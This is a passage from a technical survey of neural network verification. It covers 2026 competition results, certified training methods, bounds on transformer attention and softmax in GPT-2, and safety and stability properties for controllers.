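In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 main-track queries (95%), according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. Its share was slightly lower in 2026, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Seven of the eight additions, including the vision transformers, came from the previous year's extended track.

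On the 16 benchmarks that carried over, the share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. Even this comparison is rough, because many of the queries changed. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 sentence queries in both years, but found 647 counterexamples in 2025 and 662 in 2026.

The clearest gain was on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN went from 129 of 200 queries to 160. Its results barely changed on TinyImageNet (175 to 177) or on vision transformers (125 to 123). The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

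### Parameters, inputs and input sets

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table compares some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of the five measurements | 186 of 186 |
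| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | every pixel, slightly | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | every pixel, slightly | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel value to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

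The lattice networks can have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input set into small squares and bound the network's output on each one. A vision transformer has about a thousandth as many parameters but 3,072 inputs, which is too many to divide up this way. Its operations are also harder to relax than a ReLU.

Verifiers have improved greatly on small problems such as the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, Reluplex ran for about 110 hours on a single property and still left four networks undecided. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN answered many of them in about two seconds.

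VGG-16 has by far the most parameters in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. To see how this is possible, consider a neuron in a network's first layer with weights wᵢ. Let z be its value before ReLU at the original image. If each input in some set can change by up to ε, the neuron is unstable only when

|z| < ε · Σ|wᵢ|,

where the sum covers only the inputs that can change. In VGG-16, each first-layer neuron reads 27 values, a 3-by-3 patch in three colours. Suppose that every weight has size 0.1 and that z = 0.05. With all 27 values free to change by 2/255, the right-hand side is about 0.021, so the neuron is stable. At 8/255 it is about 0.085 and the neuron can be unstable. If only one value can change by 8/255, it falls to about 0.003 and the neuron is stable again.

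Changing one input value also affects at most 576 of VGG-16's 3.2 million first-layer neurons. More neurons are affected in later layers, but the verifier starts from a very small disturbance. Eighteen queries of such varied size are therefore weak evidence about how well VGG-16 resists changes to a whole photograph.

The MetaRoom queries are easy for a similar reason. They have thousands of inputs, but the camera moves by, for example, ten micrometres or turns by 0.00025 degrees, so each pixel can change only slightly.

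### How the benchmark designers chose the queries

A tool's success rate also depends on which queries the designers kept. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they chose images at random but removed those that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to help expose unsound tools. α,β-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore understates how often it would settle a query about a random test image. The filter also helps explain why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN for its proofs, proved nothing on either benchmark.

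The designers of a benchmark on power grids adjusted the input ranges and thresholds until a simple gradient attack failed. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes old queries and rewrites their networks, without changing the function they compute, so that stable neurons become unstable. For example, if a neuron always passes on a value z between 1 and 3, then

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

gives the same value using two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of these queries, while SuperSimple settled 52.

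Counterexamples can make a result look better than it is, as in another benchmark, which covers traffic-sign classifiers with weights and activations restricted mostly to 1 and −1. α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the 45 queries, but only by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and the rules let developers choose their own tool's settings. This doesn't invalidate the verdicts, but a user with an unfamiliar network should expect less favourable results. The organisers want to reduce this tuning.

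### Training a network on its verified bounds

The designers trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN bounds, which is one reason a verifier can handle their millions of parameters. This is a form of certified training, which changes a network's weights to tighten its verified bounds.

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising a loss that falls as the true label's score rises above the others. If the true label is i, the usual loss for one image is

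log(1 + Σⱼ exp(score of j − score of i)),

where the sum covers the wrong labels. Certified training replaces each difference with a verifier's upper bound on that difference over the whole input set. The result is an upper bound on the loss at every input in the set.

Suppose there is one wrong label, and across the input set its score comes within 1 of the true label's but no closer. The actual worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. If the verifier can only show that the wrong label's score is at most 1 above the true label's, the certified loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. Training can reduce the certified loss by making the network more robust or by making the verifier's bounds on it tighter.

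Wong and Kolter trained on their dual bound this way in 2017, which gave them the 5.82% limit on errors for their MNIST classifier. Their backward network uses the same kinds of operations as an ordinary network, so standard software can compute how the bound changes with each weight.

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that interval arithmetic could do the same job with much less computation. To keep training stable, they start with a small ε and increase it over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile, the loss shifts gradually from ordinary to certified:

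κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0.

More recent methods combine the interval bound with an attack. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, mixes the two losses:

w · certified loss + (1 − w) · loss under attack.

In the example above, if the attack finds the real worst case, setting w = 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.41. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds on a small box around the input the attack finds, instead of on the whole input set. Neither loss is a guaranteed bound on the worst case. The guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the network after training.

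### Why loose bounds can train better

Tighter bounds do not always produce better networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best results currently come from training methods based on interval arithmetic, even though it gives some of the loosest bounds.

Part of the explanation is that training changes the network in a way that makes the bound tighter. Without ReLUs, a network that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and adds them outputs 2x₁, as does a network that computes x₁ twice and adds the copies. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for the first network and the exact maximum of 2 for the second. Interval training therefore favours the second network, and it discourages weights whose effects cancel even where they would help the network classify images correctly.

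Tighter bounds can also make the loss harder to minimise. CROWN's standard rule sets the slope of a neuron's lower line to either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously.

Tighter bounds still help in some cases. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the output, and can shift to pure interval bounds during training. Kaulen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it did better when it kept more of the CROWN bound through the end of training. At 8/255, it had to shift almost entirely to interval bounds to get good results.

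### Certified accuracy and what it costs

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen supplied six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, each a seven-layer convolutional network or a wider version of one. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Standard accuracy in the table is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
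|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90% of test images correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by roughly ten percentage points at ε = 2/255, where each pixel can change by up to two steps out of 255. At ε = 8/255, the certifiably trained networks mislabel more than two in five unaltered images, and α,β-CROWN can prove robustness for only about a third of the test set.

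The timeouts make some comparisons inconclusive, such as whether the wide or the normal network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many unresolved images. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the normal network's would be 72.62%.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these used about 830 hours of computing. Ladner and colleagues include 60 of the queries in the competition as a benchmark, chosen to favour hard ones. For each network, the sample has two queries that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

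Longer time limits may add little when the goal is to compare training methods. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which reduced the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and the set of best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy stayed the same. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to raise certified accuracy.

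Their main experiment compared interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP across the whole range of trade-offs, using automated searches over 300 configurations for each method and setting. At 2/255, SABR generally had the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin. Tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by nearly six points over the best published results. At 8/255, all four methods, including the original interval training from 2018, performed about equally well. Kaulen and his coauthors conclude that progress at larger distances has stalled.

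Published certified accuracies also tend to overstate how often a proof would succeed on new images, though the proofs for individual test images remain valid. This is because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set, every resulting set of trade-offs was worse.

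### Networks trained for other purposes

A verifier can fail to prove that an ordinary network is robust either because the network isn't robust or because the verifier's bounds are too loose to show that it is. Training on adversarial examples mainly improves robustness, while certified training also tightens the bounds.

Ordinary networks often have the first problem even at modest distances, as Wong and Kolter's ordinarily trained MNIST classifier did. The competition's benchmark of small fully connected classifiers includes some trained ordinarily and others trained with interval training or a related method. Of the benchmark's 180 queries, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 and proved only 25. SuperSimple settled 147, only five fewer, so α,β-CROWN's more elaborate search gained very little within the limit of about 30 seconds per query.

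Adversarially trained networks show the second problem more clearly. Chiu and colleagues tested such networks with Euclidean balls, and α-CROWN verified almost nothing, although an attack failed on most images. Their affine-image method verified many of these images even without branch and bound. Adding branch and bound widened its lead over earlier verifiers to between 27 and 63.5 percentage points on the five networks trained without limits on how quickly their outputs can change. Better verification can therefore recover part of what certified training provides, although these networks are still small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

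### Larger images

Certified accuracy falls further on larger images with more classes. For TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, the best certified accuracy in the table is 28.35%, at a distance of just one step out of 255. The network that achieves it mislabels 58% of unaltered images. Even this figure reflects recent progress, as Kaulen and colleagues used tuning to improve on earlier TinyImageNet results by about two points in both standard and certified accuracy. For full-size photographs, the competition has only the 18 VGG-16 queries, which are too few and too varied to give a certified accuracy.

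## Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to relax than ReLU. α,β-CROWN left many queries undecided on the vision transformers in the 2026 competition, even though these have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers. Language models add a further difficulty because text is discrete, while most verifiers work with continuous input sets.

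### What attention computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. In every layer, several attention heads pass information between tokens. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can read from, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights:

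sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√D,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ),

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where D is the number of entries in a key.

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the keys both depend on the input, so both factors of each product are uncertain. The same is true when the head multiplies attention weights by values. Shi, Zhang and colleagues presented the first robustness verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and pointed out that feedforward networks contain no such products.

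### Enclosing a product

Bound propagation replaces a product with planes, as in the auto_LiRPA library. If q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k lies between k₁ and k₂, four planes enclose qk:

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂ and qk ≤ k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁,

qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁ and qk ≥ k₂q + q₂k − q₂k₂.

The McCormick inequalities bound the product qk with planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper planes are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = k = 0, these planes allow a product of 1, although the true product is 0. An attention head in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8, so with these intervals the relaxed score could be too high by 8. Softmax exponentiates the score, so that error would become a factor of about 3,000. Halving the width of both intervals cuts the error in each product to a quarter.

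A backward pass can carry only one plane per side. Shi, Zhang and colleagues always used the first plane in each row above. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine both planes by introducing a ReLU that the network itself does not contain. Call the lower planes L₁ and L₂. The tighter lower bound at any point is

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

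Bounding this ReLU from below by a line with slope α gives the plane (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. The verifier can pick α by a rule or tune it as α-CROWN does.

For example, suppose the violation is −qk, where q and k both equal an input x between −1 and 1. The true maximum of −x² is 0. L₁ alone gives the upper bound 1 + 2x, and L₂ alone gives 1 − 2x, each with a maximum of 3. With α = ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound falls to 1.

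Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative. Some were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed language model. The method's bounds were more precise than those of Shi, Zhang and colleagues on most of the 1,400 verification tasks, but took longer to compute.

### Bounding softmax

Attention weights always add up to 1, but bounding each weight with a separate interval ignores this constraint. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT also uses the constraint on the sum of the weights. On average, it certified distances 28 times as large as those certified by the best earlier method. Like Shi, Zhang and colleagues, its developers worked with sentiment classifiers.

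Later methods tightened the softmax bounds themselves. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived convex bounds that verified significantly more images than earlier linear ones on three small attention networks for MNIST. Such methods relax softmax before considering how the rest of the network uses its weights. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead start from the coefficients cⱼ that a backward pass assigns to the weights. Given an interval for each score, they compute the exact maximum of

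c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_K a_K,

where K is the number of tokens.

Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves this sum in only one direction, so the sum has a maximum where every score is at an end of its interval. To reach a maximum, the tokens with the largest coefficients should get their highest scores and the rest their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by coefficient and try only K + 1 cut-off points instead of all 2ᴷ combinations of interval ends.

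In an example with three tokens, an attention head sums the softmax weights with coefficients 1, 0 and −1, and exp(s) lies between 1 and 3 for each score s. The exact maximum is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4, reached when only the first score is high. Raising the middle score too lowers the sum to 2/7, or about 0.29. Bounding the weights separately gives 0.6 − 0.14 = 0.46, which the head cannot reach because the first weight is 0.6 only if the middle score is low, and the third is 0.14 only if that same score is high.

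Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small attention networks that split each MNIST image into 16 patches and treat each patch as a token. For a network that distinguishes zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, CROWN proved 20.3% of the correctly classified images robust, and the exact softmax bound raised this to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. No method can do better using only the coefficients and separate score intervals, so any further gain has to come from other information, such as how the scores depend on each other.

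### Conic certificates for a single head

Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the product of query and key makes transformers hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi instead blame softmax. When the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, the exact worst case for one head can be computed in polynomial time, even with softmax included. The problem becomes NP-hard, even with just two tokens, if the query also varies. The Vertex-Softmax result fits this explanation, since it solves the softmax step exactly and still leaves loose bounds.

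Ataei's relaxation puts the products of uncertain values into a positive semidefinite matrix, as semidefinite relaxations for ReLU networks do. It also relates each weight a to its logarithm t. The condition a ≥ exp(t) is convex, so the relaxation includes it exactly, using a convex set called the exponential cone. For the other direction, a ≤ exp(t), it replaces the exponential curve with a chord.

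The relaxation gap shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation's size. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves how far the head's output can move but cuts the upper limit on the gap to about a quarter, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that movement. By contrast, interval bounds can overestimate the movement by a fixed fraction however small the perturbation is.

Ataei tested the certificates on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. They were tighter than the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei perturbed the normalised vectors that each head takes as input, so the certificates do not cover the layer normalisation before the head or anything after the head.

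### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on every entry, and when it is small, dividing by it magnifies small changes. For example, if we ignore the scale and shift and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, (0.1, 0) becomes (1, −1) and (0, 0.1) becomes (−1, 1), so a change of 0.1 in each entry becomes a change of 2.

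Normalisation also limits how far the bounds can grow. Before the learned scale and shift, the entries of a normalised vector of length d add up to zero and their squares add up to at most d. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) to show that no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, however wide the earlier bounds were. GPT-2 uses vectors of length 768, so the limit is about 27.7. This limit is still loose, because the entries typically have a size of about 1.

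The competition's vision transformers avoid the problem by using batch normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages, so it is a linear operation that a verifier can handle exactly.

### Input sets for text

A small change to a word's embedding usually gives a vector that belongs to no word, whereas a small change to a pixel gives another valid image. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 per entry cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token replacement. A proof over all perturbations of this size covers infinitely many vectors but only one real prompt. The perturbation set would have to be 14 to 33 times as wide to reach even the nearest replacement. The error in a relaxed product grows with the widths of both factors, so it would become roughly 200 to 1,100 times as large.

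Checking real prompts one at a time is also impractical, because GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a model and observe its outputs may have to try every input in the set. To avoid this, the verifier needs a compact description of the set and some information about how the model works.

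Synonym lists are one way to describe the set of permitted inputs. If each of 20 words has five permitted choices, including the original, there are about 95 trillion possible sentences. A verifier can enclose the five embeddings at each position in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Once bound propagation has produced a bound that is linear in the embeddings, the verifier can maximise it one word at a time, as in the auto_LiRPA experiments. This takes 100 evaluations in total, five for each word.

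Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used DeepT to certify long sequences in which an attacker could replace every word with a synonym from a list. They estimated that checking each combination separately would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. The proofs cover every combination of listed synonyms, but not unlisted synonyms or paraphrases with a different structure. The hulls around the listed words' vectors also contain points between them, so a proof can fail because of a point that corresponds to no sentence.

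### Verifying a classifier on top of embeddings

The competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the query. It uses two datasets, one of users asking whether a chatbot is human and one of medical questions to chatbots. Its designers altered the sentences by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase them. They then used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained transformer, to convert each version into a vector.

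For each original sentence, the designers drew the smallest box around these vectors in a 30-dimensional space. The query is whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the correct label. Ladner and colleagues note that a verified classifier of this kind could screen messages before they reach a larger system.

A proof covers only the classifier and the box, so it does not show that Sentence-BERT will place a new paraphrase inside that box. Counterexamples have a similar limitation, because the classifier mislabels each of these vectors, but the vector may not be the embedding of any sentence. α,β-CROWN settled every query, but the queries did not include the transformer that produced the embeddings, so this result is weak evidence of how well the verifier would handle that transformer.

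### Attention and next-token results on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether an attention head in pretrained GPT-2 models keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when all the embeddings change slightly. They represented sets of vectors by polynomials, which keeps the products of queries and keys exact, whereas bound propagation would bound them with planes. They also bounded the model's output to check whether the most likely next token stays the same.

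In the table, "attack limit" is the share of cases in which an attack failed to change the result. This share is an upper limit on the true share of stable cases.

| What has to stay the same | Largest change per entry | Certified | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), attention in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
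| GPT-2, next token, compared with the 20 likeliest candidates | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2, next token, compared with the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | – |

Only the first row's result is fully proved. For later layers and the output, the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. The experiments estimate this error from sampled inputs and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2's output. If the error is larger somewhere between the samples, the bound can be wrong. A sampled estimate therefore does not guarantee soundness, although Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound. They found no counterexample in attacks on 450 combinations of sample and perturbation size. They also prove a limit on the error, but it is looser and the main experiments do not use it.

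The first-layer proofs can still reveal differences between heads that individual prompts don't show. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to an earlier occurrence of the same token. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005, they certified the attention target of one head on all 60 sentences and that of the other on only one. The second head was already less consistent on the unaltered sentences, showing the expected behaviour on 36 of the 60.

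### Interpretable stand-ins for parts of a model

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vectors inside a model from a few active features, many of which have labels people can understand. A transcoder does the same for the output of one of the model's feedforward layers. If either reconstruction is inaccurate, the feature labels may describe something the model does not compute.

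They first attacked these stand-ins in five model families with up to about 2 billion parameters. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the lists of the 20 most active features before and after the change to 0.27. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

They then used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a stand-in and the part it copies. For a transcoder T and a feedforward part M, the property is

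|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every entry, for every h in the input set.

A search over δ finds the smallest limit the verifier can prove, and an attack gives a lower bound on the true difference. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proved limit was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own vectors can change when the input changes. In later layers, the proved limits and the differences found by attacks both grew, so the stand-ins become less accurate there, and loose bounds are not the only cause of the larger limits.

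Training on verified bounds lowered the proved limit for the layer-6 autoencoder by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Verifiers cannot yet propagate a useful input set through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran perturbed sentences through GPT-2 and built a set around the vectors that reached each layer. A sentence outside the sample could produce a vector outside that set. Ladner and Althoff also verified stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, but these results also cover only individual components.

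To join the proofs, the verifier would have to show that every output of one block lies inside the next block's input set. The current sets are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them makes each proof harder and can require larger sets in later blocks.

### From one component to a whole answer

Even when an attention head's target is stable, other heads and later layers can still change the prediction. A head can also change its target without affecting the next token.

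Another approach is to change the model until its behaviour is simple enough to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a symbolic program that handles quotation marks. A solver verified that the resulting three-connection circuit matches the program on 1,280 fixed prompts and is robust to small continuous changes. The paper says that this does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

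Research on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026) by Duong, Le and Nguyen, who helped develop NeuralSAT. According to its subtitle, it is a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a type of set that a verifier can use to enclose the values inside a model.

The models people use today are far larger than GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2, and developers often do not publish the sizes of frontier models. Even for GPT-2 medium, computing bounds for attention in the second layer alone took about 45 minutes per sample.

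The output results also cover only one token. A model writes an answer one token at a time and adds each token to its next input. If the model always picks the most likely token, a verifier can prove that the whole answer stays the same by proving that each token does. If the verifier had a 90% chance of certifying each token, independently of the others, it would certify a whole ten-token answer only about 35% of the time. A model that chooses tokens at random can give many different answers to the same prompt. An agent that uses tools also reads text that was not in the original prompt, so a proof about its behaviour would have to cover that text too.

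## Properties that can be specified and properties that cannot

Most of the queries so far concern robustness, but verifiers can also check safety rules for aircraft and the stability of a drone, and compare two networks. A property written as an input set and an output condition may not capture what people want from the network, and for some AI systems nobody knows how to write down the property.

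### Collision-avoidance rules

The 45 small ACAS Xu networks take up less than 3 MB and replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network scores the possible advisories and selects the one with the lowest score. Engineers can describe an encounter by ranges of distance, angle and speed, which form the input set.

| Input set | Output condition |
|---|---|
| The intruder is distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit |
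| Similar encounters | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score |
| The intruder is directly ahead | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest (best) score |
| The intruder is near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" has the lowest score |

The "strong right" rule translates into four linear inequalities, one for each competing advisory. The rule for an intruder directly ahead takes more work, because only one of the other four advisories has to beat "clear of conflict". The violation is therefore

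the smallest of the four differences (score of another advisory − score of "clear of conflict"),

which is positive only when "clear of conflict" beats all four. Since min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q), a few extra ReLUs can compute this minimum. The verifier can add them to the network and maximise the result as usual.

The competition uses ten such rules. Ladner and colleagues apply four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

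### Monotonicity

A network is monotone if raising its inputs never lowers its output. To test this from a starting point x₀, Dvijotham and colleagues let the input set contain the points x whose coordinates are all at least as large as those of x₀, and require

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ 0.

Here f(x₀) is a known number, so the condition is linear in the output.

To prove that the network is monotone, the verifier has to cover every starting point, and one such query covers only one. In the small example from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the output is 0 at (0, 0) and can never be negative, so the query at that point returns yes. But the output at (0, −1) is 1, and raising x₂ from −1 to 0 lowers it to 0.

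Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will keep working, based on recent sensor readings. Some queries in this benchmark shift the readings by 5% to 20% and check that the estimate moves in the right direction. Others check robustness and range properties. Seven tools settled all 62 queries.

### Stability of a neural controller

A neural controller receives the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. Li and colleagues show how to write the controller's stability as a verification query. To show stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. V must also decrease at every step from any other state, so V(g(x)) < V(x), where g(x) is the state one step after x. V can itself be a neural network.

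In one worked example, the input set contains every state whose two coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and the condition is

V(g(x)) − 0.9·V(x) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

The verifier bounds the controller, the equations of motion and V together as a single computation graph. The small tolerance is needed because both terms are zero at the resting state, where even a slightly loose bound would fail. With this tolerance, applying the condition repeatedly shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, so the state comes close to rest but may not reach it. The argument assumes that the state stays inside the box, which needs its own proof.

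The 2026 competition included 80 stability queries about a simulated quadrotor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 68, and no other tool proved any. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations themselves.

A Lyapunov query covers one step. Other properties concern a controller's behavior over time, and a separate competition tests verifiers on them (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In its cruise-control problem, the car in front brakes when the following car is 79 to 100 units behind and moving at a speed of 30 to 30.2 units. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a verifier has to track the set of possible states through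 about 50 runs of the network and the motion between them.

The ACAS Xu rules differ from collision avoidance in the same way. A rule can establish that one advisory is right for an encounter, but not that a sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* includes a related system, VerticalCAS, in which a network issues a new advisory every second and the aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

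### Counting switches and adding digits

Dvijotham and colleagues also bounded two quantities that no single linear condition describes.

For the first task, they trained classifiers on the history of 10,000 software repositories on GitHub. Each day, the classifier predicts whether a repository will pass 40 commits (saved changes) within 250 days. Its inputs include the share of time left and the progress towards 40 commits. A useful classifier's prediction should not keep switching, so they asked how many times it could switch if an attacker altered the input features by up to 3% at every time step.

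The method has two stages:

1. For each day, the verifier tries to rule out each label. A label that it cannot rule out counts as reachable.
2. A dynamic program finds the sequence of reachable labels with the most switches. For each label k on day t, it computes the most switches possible so far:

   s_t(k) = max over labels j reachable on day t − 1 of [s_{t−1}(j) + 1 if j ≠ k, or s_{t−1}(j) if j = k].

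Suppose both labels are reachable on day 1, only "will pass" on day 2, both on day 3, and only "won't pass" on day 4. The label can then switch at most twice, for example from "won't pass" to "will pass" and back. Counting a label as reachable when its query is undecided can't lower this maximum, so it remains a valid upper bound.

On average across 100 unseen repositories, early predictions were easy to attack because the classifier had little information. The gap between the verified bound and the best attack showed how much uncertainty remained on each day.

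The second task starts with two handwritten digits. An attacker may change both images but has one budget ε for the total change, and tries to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum s:

maximise |label of a + label of b − s|, where εₐ + ε_b ≤ ε.

Sharing one budget across the images can reduce the largest error an attacker can cause. Suppose the digits are 3 and 5, and that turning the 3 into an 8 takes a change of at least 0.06, while turning the 5 into a 9 takes at least 0.05. With a separate budget of 0.1 for each image, the attacker could do both and cause an error of 9. With a shared budget of 0.1, the attacker can do only one, so the largest error from these changes is 5.

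Dvijotham and colleagues report tight bounds for an adversarially trained sigmoid network with two hidden layers. They plot the result for one randomly chosen pair of images, so it shows that such a property can be bounded but is little evidence of how tight the bounds usually are.

### Input sets from a generative model

Pixel limits describe noise well, but not a car moving closer or a digit leaning to one side. A generative model can describe such changes with a few numbers. The verifier treats the generator and the network under test as one combined network, whose inputs are the generator's inputs.

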